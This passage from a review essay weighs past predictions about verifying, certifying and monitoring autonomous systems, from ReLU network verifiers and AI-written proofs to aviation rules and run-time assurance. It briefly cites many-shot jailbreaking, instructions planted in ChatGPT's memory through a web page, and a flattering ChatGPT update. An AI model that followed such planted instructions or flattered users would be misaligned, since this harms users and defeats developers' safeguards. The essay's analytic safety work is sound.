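Splitting the problem into cases recovers this fact. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, h₁ is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the true upper bound is 1 and the specification holds.

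A verifier may have to consider two cases for every ReLU unit, because the unit can either pass on its value or output 0. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ cases, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. A good verifier can discard large groups of cases that are impossible or irrelevant, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, so a verifier that does well on most networks may still be too slow on others.

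Newer tools avoid many splits by using sloping bounds instead of fixed ones. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both hidden units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, and the tool finds the true bound without splitting. Sloping bounds are usually less exact on real networks, so the tools still split, but less often.

### From collision avoidance to image recognition

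The main test of Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The system's original table of advice took 2 gigabytes. Engineers had replaced it with 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each, which together took less than 3 megabytes. Testers had previously run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad advice in situations that were not simulated.

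Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Some properties applied to many networks, which made 171 problems. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. Earlier tools had only handled networks with about 20 hidden units. Verification was still slow. Proving one property for 41 of the networks took about 110 hours.

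Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated a rule that the networks should never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The researchers accepted this behaviour because the networks had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, so these 35 exposed an error in the specification. The remaining one revealed a real inconsistency, which the researchers planned to correct by retraining the network.

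Since 2020, researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition. The 2025 edition used a slightly larger set of 186 ACAS Xu problems and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools solved all of them, proving 139 properties and refuting 47 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Faster hardware and better methods both contributed to this improvement. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the other networks.

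| Network | Learned numbers | Property | Problems solved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight controller | 275 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Variants of a sentence get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to a picture don't change its label | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The same | 129 of 200 |
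| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The same | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem for VGG16, which has 138 million learned numbers, but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG16 problems allowed changes to only one pixel, which probably left most units unable to switch on or off. The α,β-CROWN team also left out the easiest transformer problems when it proposed that set. Still, transformers contain curved functions that are harder to bound than ReLU, and LLMs are transformers with billions of learned numbers or more.

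The overall results for 2026 look better than this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner solved 3,164 of 3,373 main-track problems, or 94%. That total gives too favorable an impression, because nearly a third of the problems came from the small sentence classifiers.

Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the tools could prove that about 35% of the pictures would keep their correct labels. The classifiers labelled only 58% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network. The leading model on RobustBench scores 73.7% against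 the same strength of attack, but that figure comes from trying known attacks and does not guarantee the same accuracy against others.

The verifiers can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, the tool that placed fourth gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers would like each tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

The prediction that proofs would not scale to large learned systems was right, though small networks turned out to be much easier to verify than they had seemed in 2017. Driverless taxis went into service without such proofs, and there is no good evidence that a missing proof kept a vehicle off the road or caused a crash. The verdict for machines that act physically is therefore "has not arisen", although aircraft regulators may demand more. The verdict for language-model systems is "caused harm without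 holding back use", because developers released models whose restrictions they could not prove reliable, and attackers got around them.

### AI makes proofs cheaper

Neither explanation allowed for AI that writes proofs. The AI uses a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). A person or an AI model writes a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The model can make mistakes along the way because the kernel rejects any proof with a gap.

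OpenAI took 17 hours to verify the proof in a 166-page mathematics paper in Lean. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that the same work would have taken people 132,800 person-hours. The estimate assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of an undergraduate textbook, and comparing hours leaves out the cost of the computing. But even if Cook's figure is a hundred times too high, people would have needed about 1,300 person-hours, nearly 80 times as long as OpenAI took.

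Proofs about software used to take similarly large amounts of work. The team that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel in 2009 needed about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) noted that formal methods were uncommon even among engineers who built medical devices and aircraft, and forecast that AI would make these methods mainstream.

Since then, several groups have reported writing proofs with much less work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how its author used Claude to produce a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof by hand had taken several months. The same article mentions a Microsoft team that verified about 50 standard algorithms and data structures within weeks, with over 100,000 lines of proof. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*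 (2026), a general-purpose AI agent worked without help from a Coq expert and proved all 217 statements that researchers had chosen from RustBelt, a project on the safety of the programming language Rust.

These reports are probably too favourable, because people are more likely to publish successes. The original RustBelt proofs have also been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an engineer at the software company Galois, was more cautious. It found that Claude could complete many difficult steps but still needed an expert to manage the whole proof. In May 2026, Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code was still too expensive for most production software.

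Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, as engineers rewrite it in Rust. A Lean project presentation (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on the library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The proofs also adapt when engineers change the code to suit new processors, which suggests that rigidity is a much smaller problem for ordinary software than it was in 2018.

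Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude to build vibecheck, a verifier for neural networks, in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. Vibecheck mostly combines already published methods, so it shows that verifiers have become easier to build, not that they can now handle much larger networks.

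Better proof-writing can't help when the property is false. In 2025 the winning tool refuted 647 of the 1,080 properties of the sentence classifiers. If even one input makes a language model break a rule, nobody can prove that the model always follows that rule. Developers would first have to build a model that does.

### What a cheap proof still needs from people

A proof covers only what its model includes. After AI agents produced a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program, a security researcher tested it with many unusual inputs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the researcher reports a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that a Lean program needs to run. The proof did not cover the runtime.

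People must also check that the theorem states what they intended. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes a program for which Claude wrote some of the proofs. Lean's kernel checked all of them, but human reviewers still had to check that the theorems expressed the intended properties.

Sometimes an existing program or text can supply the specification. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean and proved that the translations matched the originals. They did 97% of this without human help, and the company estimated that the verification would have taken people 2.5 years of work. No one had to decide what "correct" meant, because a correct translation was one that matched the textbook. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues had AI agents infer specifications from unverified code. This is useful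 for preserving a program's behavior, but if that behavior is wrong, the inferred specification may require the new program to repeat it.

Famous mathematical problems come with good specifications. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, fits in a single sentence, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning long before anyone proved it. "Drive safely" is nothing like this, although engineers can formalise parts of it. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a formula for the minimum safe distance d behind another car:

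d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the reaction time. The car behind may accelerate at up to a before it reacts, and it then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at B at most. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then about 40 metres, but it would be 22 metres if b were 6.

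A proof assistant can confirm that no rear-end collision will occur if these assumptions hold, but it can't determine how hard a particular car will brake on a wet road with worn tyres. Somebody has to choose a value for b, and a very cautious choice would leave gaps so large that other drivers would keep cutting in. The formula also covers only rear-end collisions. Rules for junctions, cyclists and ambulances need further assumptions about what other people will do.

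Proofs about physical machines work best when the machines operate in simple surroundings. *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how Platzer's verification tool helped prove that trains following the European Train Control System would not collide. Trains stay on their tracks and follow a signalling system, so engineers can describe their possible movements with a few equations, which they can't do for city traffic.

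Language models pose a harder specification problem. The competition's work on sentence classifiers is among the few serious attempts to verify anything about language. One classifier recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is a robot. Researchers took a sentence, made variants with the same meaning, and used another network to turn each variant into 30 numbers, which define a point in 30-dimensional space. They drew a box around these points. The specification required the classifier to give every point in the box the same label.

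The box only roughly covers "every way of asking this question". It contains points that no real sentence produces, so a counterexample may be harmless, and it leaves out some ways of asking. The proof also doesn't cover the network that produced the numbers. Recognising one kind of question is far easier to specify than "be helpful", because good advice depends on what the user needs and what will happen if they follow it.

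The prediction about specification has held up better than the one about proof. As it implied, easier proofs have spread mainly in mathematics, and in cryptography and other software where people can state what they want. In language-model systems, the difficulty of specification has caused harm without holding back use. For example, the ChatGPT update of April 2025 encouraged users' doubts and anger, and OpenAI's tests before release had included no specific check for excessive flattery.

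The verdict for machines that act physically is "arose in another form". Seshia and colleagues were right that engineers could write useful rules for a whole vehicle, and developers released their cars without waiting for a complete set. But a car that follows sensible rules may still drive badly. For example, a driverless taxi that stops on a freeway keeps its distance from everything ahead, but another car may hit it from behind.

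### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply formal methods to far more capable AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a general plan. Its co-authors include Seshia and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed a related programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million.

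The plan requires a world model, which predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then prove that the actions meet the specification according to the world model, though the proof may establish only a limit on the probability of harm. The world model and the specification closely correspond to E and Φ in the earlier work of Seshia and colleagues.

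Supporters argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for very capable systems, which may behave well in tests and badly afterwards. They also argue that the size of an AI model needn't be an obstacle, because the proofs would cover what the model proposes rather than the model itself. For example, a model could propose a plan for running part of an electricity grid and supply a proof that the plan never overloads a line. A small, trusted program would check the proof and reject the plan if it found an error. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which can be extremely hard, so recent progress in AI-written proofs makes this part of the proposal considerably more plausible.

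Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols and that strong guarantees about the physical world would require models and measurements far more detailed than people have. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε if the world model is right, and the probability that the model is wrong in some important way is δ. The most that can be guaranteed is then

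probability of harm ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a hundred, their total is about one in a hundred, so a stronger proof would barely improve the guarantee.

Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can include a wide range of outcomes, and engineers can monitor the real system and hand control to a simpler system when events depart from the predictions. This is a reasonable answer for electricity grids, where the physics is well understood and sensors can measure the current in each line. It is much less convincing for a chatbot that gives personal advice. The world model would have to predict how millions of people will react to what they read, and nobody knows how to build one accurate enough to make δ small.

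## Did systems that learn after deployment, and the rules for certifying them, hold back use?

A proof or a test result applies only to the version of a system that engineers checked. If a survey drone keeps learning in flight, its behaviour next month may differ from what its makers tested. In 2014 the National Research Council committee on civil aviation counted this among the hardest obstacles to autonomous aircraft. It also warned that aviation authorities had no accepted way to approve such machines.

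### Fourteen barriers and eight projects

After experts briefed the National Research Council committee, each member wrote a personal list of research priorities. The members pooled and discussed these lists until they agreed on eight projects. They considered ranking the projects by how many barriers each would help overcome, but every project addressed several barriers, and advanced autonomous aircraft would eventually need the results of all eight. They therefore sorted the projects into two groups of four by urgency and difficulty. Writing separate lists before the discussion probably made the members' choices more independent, although they had all heard the same briefings.

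The committee did not rank its fourteen barriers either, but it called four of them particularly challenging.

| Barrier | The committee's concern | Among the hardest four |
|---|---|---|
| Communications and data | Remotely piloted aircraft need scarce radio bandwidth | – |
| Cyberphysical security | Connected aircraft give attackers more ways in | – |
| Decision making by adaptive or nondeterministic systems | Engineers have no accepted way to design and test them | Yes |
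| Diversity of aircraft | New systems must share the sky with very old aircraft, some without radios | – |
| Human–machine integration | People and machines must work together in ways nobody has yet identified | – |
| Sensing, perception and cognition | Weak perception limits independent operation | – |
| Complexity and resilience | A local disturbance may disrupt the whole aviation system | – |
| Verification and validation | Existing methods are insufficient | Yes |
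| Airspace access | Unmanned aircraft need case-by-case permission | – |
| Certification process | Existing criteria ignore the special features of autonomous systems | Yes |
| Equivalent level of safety | Rules written to protect people on board suit unmanned aircraft badly | – |
| Trust in adaptive or nondeterministic systems | Official approval alone will not make people trust them | Yes |
| Legal issues | Liability and privacy law are unsettled | – |
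| Social issues | The public may object on grounds of privacy or safety | – |

Some of these headings, such as "legal issues", are almost too broad to be wrong. The four hardest barriers are easier to check because the committee explained how they would slow the use of autonomous aircraft, and it based its research projects on that explanation.

| Project | Examples of the work | Group |
|---|---|---|
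| Behaviour of adaptive and nondeterministic systems | Describe and limit their behaviour throughout their working lives | Most urgent and difficult |
| Operation without continuous human oversight | Build aircraft that handle failures and avoid traffic unattended | Most urgent and difficult |
| Modelling and simulation | Train and test systems in millions of simulated situations | Most urgent and difficult |
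| Verification, validation and certification | Write new standards and find ways to keep retesting systems | Most urgent and difficult |
| Nontraditional methods and technologies | Find safe ways to accept open-source software and consumer electronics | Also high priority |
| Roles of personnel and systems | Decide how people and machines should divide the work | Also high priority |
| Safety and efficiency | Search accident records for cases where autonomy would have helped | Also high priority |
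| Stakeholder trust | Match a machine's authority to the trust it has earned | Also high priority |

Ten years later, Natasha Neogi of NASA presented a list of research issues to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024) repeated six of the eight projects almost word for word. The main change was replacing "increasingly autonomous systems" with "AI/ML components". The repetition suggests that researchers had not finished the work, but it is weak evidence that the committee chose well, since the wording clearly comes from the committee's list.

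### Why approval assumes a repeatable answer

When engineers test a conventional aircraft system, they give it a known input and compare the output with a prediction, allowing for measurement error. A successful test is useful because the system should respond the same way whenever it gets that input. The National Research Council committee argued that this reasoning fails for adaptive and nondeterministic systems, because the same test may give a different result when repeated.

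The committee wanted testers to ask instead whether a system consistently produced an acceptable outcome across a representative set of conditions. Testers would also need to understand how the system reached its decisions. The committee doubted that even a statistical evaluation would always be enough.

The FAA's software guidance caused a further difficulty by requiring developers to examine and test every logical path through a program. The committee thought this would become impossible as programs grew. The program that runs a trained network, by contrast, may be short, with few branches, so engineers can test every path and still learn almost nothing about whether the network's millions of weights are right.

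Aviation rules also assumed that people made the decisions. An authority could assess the aircraft and its crew separately because the pilot was responsible for how the automation was used. If the machine also makes decisions, the authority has to assess how the two work together. The FAA would have to change its regulations, advice to industry and instructions to staff. The committee expected this to be slow but possible, since the agency had already made such changes for electronic flight controls and composite materials.

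A network with frozen weights normally gives the same picture the same score every time, but it is still hard to certify. Neogi pointed out that engineers can test a metal part at a few loads and infer how it will behave in between, because physical behaviour is usually continuous. They can't rely on the same inference for learned software, because a slight change to a picture can fool an image classifier.

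### Most developers stopped the learning before release

The committee expected many advanced systems to be adaptive, nondeterministic or both. Most developers instead train a network, test it and freeze its weights before deployment. The 2025 guidebook from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering says that the problems of learning during use may arise in "some systems". In its example, a ground vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable, but the vehicle could then start avoiding harmless brown ground. A system may also forget its training for rare emergencies because it keeps learning from routine operation.

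Certification itself may have kept adaptive systems out of use, in which case their absence would support the committee. Neogi advised aviation developers to start with machine learning in design and maintenance, then move to flight systems that had finished learning before installation. But chatbot developers, who usually need no approval, also freeze their weights. This lets them test a fixed version before release and keeps strangers from retraining it. Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which learned from Twitter users, was producing racist posts within a day of its release in March 2016, and Microsoft withdrew it. Some of those posts just repeated what users had told it to say, so learning was only part of the problem.

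Continued learning did spread in recommendation systems, which choose the next video or advertisement. Companies update these models constantly from users' clicks, because a bad recommendation usually does little harm. This suggests that the harm a mistake could do mattered at least as much as certification.

### Frozen weights, changing behaviour

Developers who freeze a network still replace it with new versions. A language model may get a new version every few weeks, sometimes under the same name, and a business that tested its product with the old version may find that the new one behaves differently. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users was released this way. The network had not learned in use, but to users, a familiar system now answered the same question differently.

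Software updates also change cars after they are sold. In October 2021 Tesla sent new driver-assistance software to 11,704 cars, and some of them gave false collision warnings or braked without reason. The company withdrew the software within about a day and later filed a recall. An update can spread a new fault to every car as quickly as it can correct an old one, within days. Since July 2024 the makers of all new cars in the EU have needed an approved system for managing software updates, and they must ask the authority to review changes that affect a car's approval.

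Language models can also adapt within a conversation while their weights stay fixed. The reply y depends on the weights w, the context c and the latest request x:

y = f(w, c, x)

The context contains the conversation so far and may also include notes from earlier conversations. If an operator corrects the model's first two flight plans, its third may be better because the corrections are now in the context. By the committee's definition, this is an adaptive system, since experience changes its response to the same request. The learning can also be harmful. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a long prompt containing many invented examples of a chatbot answering dangerous questions could get a model to answer one. The same year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page to plant false instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, where they affected later conversations.

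Random sampling makes the output nondeterministic even if the context is identical. A program turns the network's score zᵢ for each possible token into a probability:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

The "temperature" T controls how much chance affects a model's choices. Suppose a model planning a drone's escape gives "climb" a score of 2 and "turn" a score of 1, with no other options. It chooses "climb" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. Near T = 0 it almost always chooses "climb", though replies can still vary slightly because busy servers may add the same numbers in a different order.

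Testers can deal with this randomness by repeating each request. If one reply in 100 is dangerous, a single test will miss the problem 99% of the time, but 300 tests will find it about 95% of the time. This costs money, but it is routine for software that answers in seconds. New versions and growing memories are harder to handle because they change the system being tested.

The verdict on adaptive and nondeterministic decision making is "arose in another form" for both kinds of system. The committee was right that behaviour would change after approval or release, but the main causes were developers' updates and information from users. The weights stayed fixed within each version.

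### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

The committee asked for monitoring and limits on what adaptive systems could do. Run-time assurance is a way to provide both without first proving that the complex software is safe. It has four parts:

1. The complex controller, perhaps a neural network, proposes each movement.
2. The monitor checks whether the machine could still reach safety if the complex controller made its worst permitted move.
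3. The recovery controller carries out a simple manoeuvre that engineers have checked thoroughly, such as braking to a hover.
4. The switching rule gives control to the recovery controller when the safety margin runs out, and returns it only when the machine is well inside the limit again.

The margin for returning control has to be larger than the margin for taking it away, or control could keep switching between the two controllers at the boundary.

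Suppose a survey drone must not cross the edge of a field next to an airport. It flies towards the edge at v = 20 metres per second. The monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds and the brakes need another 0.5 seconds to respond, so the total delay is t = 0.6 seconds. During that time the complex controller might accelerate at up to a = 3 metres per second squared. The brakes then slow the drone at b = 4, and its position reading may be wrong by e = 3 metres. Adapting Mobileye's formula for cars, with an allowance for the position error, gives the distance it needs:

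d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b + e

= 12 + 0.5 + 59.4 + 3, or about 75 metres

The monitor must therefore act while the edge is still at least 75 metres away. If it acted only at 50 metres, the drone could end up 25 metres outside the field. At half the speed, the drone would need only 27 metres. At full speed, a tailwind that reduced its braking to 3 metres per second squared would raise the distance to 95 metres. Designing for that tailwind at all times makes the drone safer but less useful. In a field 400 metres wide, it could fly straight across at full speed only in the middle 210 metres, compared with the 250 metres that calm air would allow.

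This calculation holds for any complex controller that stays within the assumed acceleration, including one that learns in flight, unless the same fault also misleads the monitor. Suppose the complex controller heads for the edge on one flight in 100, and the monitor or the recovery controller fails independently on one flight in 10,000. The drone will then leave the field about once in a million flights. If a bad satellite signal also misleads both controllers once in 100,000 flights, the total risk rises to about eleven in a million, nearly all of it from the shared signal.

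The Pentagon's guidebook recommends run-time assurance for 12 of its 15 challenges, including dynamic learning. The requirements challenge is not among the 12, which makes sense because a monitor can only enforce a limit that someone has specified. The guidebook calls defining a safety boundary with many dimensions "a significant challenge" and notes that the monitor also needs verification. A rule such as "do not land near people" is much harder to define than a boundary on a map, which is relatively easy, because the monitor would have to recognise people and might need a learned component of its own.

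Some machines also lack a safe manoeuvre to fall back on. A quadcopter can hover, but an aeroplane has to keep flying.

### From collision avoidance to AI-flown fighters

Aircraft used this approach before learned controllers were ready for it. AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a report from the American professional society for aerospace engineers, gives automatic collision avoidance as an example. The US Air Force began fitting such a system to F-16 fighters in 2014. If a pilot loses consciousness and the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control. The "complex controller" here is the pilot. In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published a method for limiting the behaviour of complex flight software, and the 2021 revision named run-time assurance in its title.

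AI later flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for tests. In May 2024 the aircraft carried Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force. *Agility Matters* (Zacharias, 2024) reports that a neural network had full control of the aircraft and performed dogfighting manoeuvres about as well as an experienced F-16 pilot. The project took five years. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

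Kerianne Hobbs, who led safe autonomy work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, concluded from the programme that traditional verification and validation would not help the Air Force use such technology quickly. Zacharias describes run-time assurance as a useful way to enforce limits. But the X-62A also carried human safety pilots, so its flights can't show how well an automatic monitor would have worked alone.

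Run-time assurance scores "partly adopted" both for machines that act physically and for language-model systems. Developers of language-model systems often use a second program to screen requests and replies and to substitute a refusal when it blocks one. This program is usually a neural network too, so it is not as simple or as easy to check as an aircraft monitor.

### Civil aviation is still writing the rules

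SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European aviation counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. In August 2025 they aimed to publish their main standard, ED-324 or ARP6983, in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion document on example uses has slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, when a study of reinforcement learning is also due. The work has taken seven years so far, with contributors from industry, universities and the authorities, which suggests that the problem was at least as hard as the 2014 committee thought.

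The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved further towards binding rules. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts decision-related AI into three levels. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI acts under their oversight, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no human intervention. The agency proposed its first detailed requirements in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply those requirements to particular parts of aviation.

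*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 EASA had not yet answered the comments on its first proposal or published its second. The first proposal covers AI that assists or cooperates with people, so it leaves out the unattended aircraft that interested the 2014 committee. EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to Level 3 and reinforcement learning in June.

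Developers can still seek approval for individual products. EASA says they can use its 2024 guidance to prepare for certification until formal rules exist, and it applied parts of the guidance to a visual landing aid from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. The FAA's 2024 AI safety roadmap treats systems that have finished learning separately from those that continue to learn, but it is a plan of work and sets no certification requirements.

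Regulators more readily allowed autonomous systems without learned components. In 2020 the FAA approved Garmin's Autoland, which uses conventional software to land a small aircraft if the pilot becomes incapacitated. The FAA's 2016 rule for small commercial drones also ended much of the case-by-case permission that the committee had criticised, provided that operators kept the drones in sight. Flights beyond the operator's sight generally still needed a waiver, and the FAA did not propose a general rule for them until August 2025.

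The verdict for civil aviation is that certification held back use. Neogi's presentation gave NASA's position that machine learning would not spread widely in safety-critical aviation until someone could properly assure it. The AIAA report names safety assurance as one of the field's two most critical gaps, but Neogi helped write it, so the two opinions are not fully independent. The missed publication dates are better evidence because they are delays that have already happened.

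### Roads in America, Britain and the European Union

Car makers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for features such as brakes and airbags. No federal authority has to approve the driving software before sale, though the regulator can demand a recall if a defect appears later. A company could therefore put driverless software into an ordinary car without waiting for anyone to invent a way to certify it.

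States add their own rules. Arizona, where Waymo's public driverless service began in 2020, required little more than notice and a statement that the cars complied with the law. California required permits from two agencies, and Waymo could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. San Francisco is also harder to drive in, so the permits account for only part of the three-year gap.

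Vehicles without a steering wheel show the effect more clearly, because some federal standards were written for vehicles with a human driver on board. Nuro received an exemption for its small delivery vehicle in February 2020, after waiting more than a year. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise requested one in 2022 for the Origin, a driverless shuttle. They still had no decision when General Motors shelved the vehicle in July 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty and cost. Waymo avoided this obstacle by using modified ordinary cars.

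Before selling a car model in the EU, a maker needs type approval, an authority's confirmation that the model meets the rules. This requirement still allowed some automated driving. In December 2021 Mercedes-Benz won approval for a system that could drive on motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour while the driver did something else. The EU's 2022 rules allowed approval of fully driverless vehicles, but limited each type of car to 1,500 a year.

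Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a car to be authorised before it can legally count as self-driving. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, and in June 2025 it brought small commercial pilots forward to spring 2026. By then, large driverless taxi services had been running for years in the United States and China. The approval rules were probably not the only reason Europe was later, because most of the leading companies were American or Chinese and launched first in their own countries.

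### Did certification matter only where the law required it?

Developers in the United States, Britain and the EU released general-purpose language models without the kind of official approval that aircraft need. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their models and assess the risks of the most capable ones, but it does not require a certificate before release. A product that contains a model may still need approval for a regulated use, such as medical diagnosis.

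China's rules of August 2023, by contrast, require a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after receiving approval.

| Domain | Approval needed before use? | What happened | Verdict on certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned components in civil aircraft | Yes | General rules still unfinished in late 2026 | Held back use |
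| US military test aircraft | Yes, from the military itself | A network flew a fighter within five years | Has not arisen |
| American cars with ordinary controls | Not federally, but in some states | Phoenix opened about three years before San Francisco | Held back use in some states |
| American vehicles without a steering wheel | Yes, by exemption | The Origin never received a decision | Held back use |
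| Driverless vehicles in Britain and the EU | Yes | Pilots and limited numbers | Held back use |
| Language models in the United States, Britain and the EU | Generally no | Rapid public release | Has not arisen |
| Public chatbots in China | Yes | Ernie Bot waited about five months | Held back use |

The pattern fits the claim that certification held back use only where the law required approval first, though this is partly true by definition, since nobody waits for a certificate they don't need. The variation in the length of the delay is more informative. Chinese officials approved a chatbot within months, while European and American authorities have spent years on learned components for aircraft. A legal requirement creates a long delay mainly when the authority demands evidence that engineers don't yet know how to produce. The Chinese assessment mostly covered content and security, and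 it did not require proof that the model would never fail.

Regulators can also interrupt the use of a product that needed no approval before release. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023. The authority was enforcing privacy law after release, so the case doesn't contradict the claim about certification.

Public acceptance may matter more than certification for airliners. The committee cited a 2011 survey in which 63% of respondents would support cargo aircraft with no pilot on board, but only 8% would support passenger aircraft without one. Support for autonomous passenger flights rose to 77% if a pilot on board could intervene. Those answers are old and concern aircraft that nobody had flown in. If attitudes are still similar, a finished certification standard would increase the use of pilotless cargo aircraft and survey drones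 much more than the use of pilotless passenger aircraft.

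## Did opaque decisions and misplaced human trust hold autonomous systems back?

Even after a machine is approved, operators, passengers and commanders must be willing to rely on it. The roadmaps expected that people would need to see why a machine made a decision, and that they would trust machines too little or too much. The roadmaps often treated these two problems as one.

Opaque decisions and misplaced trust can each occur without the other. An operator who doesn't know how a survey drone's software recognises gliders may still fly it for years because it has never hit one. Another may have read a full account of the software and still stop watching the sky.

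### What explanations were supposed to do

In 2016, a Defense Science Board study group listed the lack of four properties among the barriers to trust. Observability means people can see what the machine is doing. Predictability means they get enough warning of what it will do next. Directability means they can correct or stop it in time. Auditability means it keeps a permanent, comprehensible record of the reasons for its decisions. Only auditability clearly requires knowing the machine's reasons. A drone that displays its planned route and has a stop button does well on the other three even if nobody knows why it chose that route.

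The study group also predicted that, without trust, the armed forces would adopt autonomous systems only in extreme cases, such as missions they could not otherwise perform. It warned that people would misuse the machines if they trusted them too much or too little.

In 2018, Haugh and colleagues were more specific about explanations and listed four uses for them. The table shows how these apply to a survey drone that has swerved with no obstacle in its path.

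| Use | What an explanation would provide |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Engineers learn that the software mistook the edge of a cloud for a glider |
| Prediction | The operator expects more swerves under broken cloud |
| Bounding | The owner restricts flights under broken cloud or adds a monitor |
| Trust | The crew relies on the drone in clear weather and watches it closely in broken cloud |

An explanation that suits one use may not suit another. Engineers may need thousands of measurements, while an operator needs a sentence.

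To get those measurements, Haugh and colleagues wanted cognitive instrumentation of the software's internal states, which they compared to measuring temperature and pressure in hardware. They stressed that the readings would not be explanations, because a complete set would be too complicated to understand and a small set might leave out the cause. They also saw promise in machines that report their own reasons, but testers would still have to look inside the machine to check that its reports were true.

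### DARPA's attempt to build explanations

DARPA made the largest organised attempt to solve the problem. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) presented the programme to prospective applicants and predicted that machines would be less effective if they could not explain their decisions to users. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. It was meant to help people who would use the software without having built it, such as intelligence analysts and drone operators.

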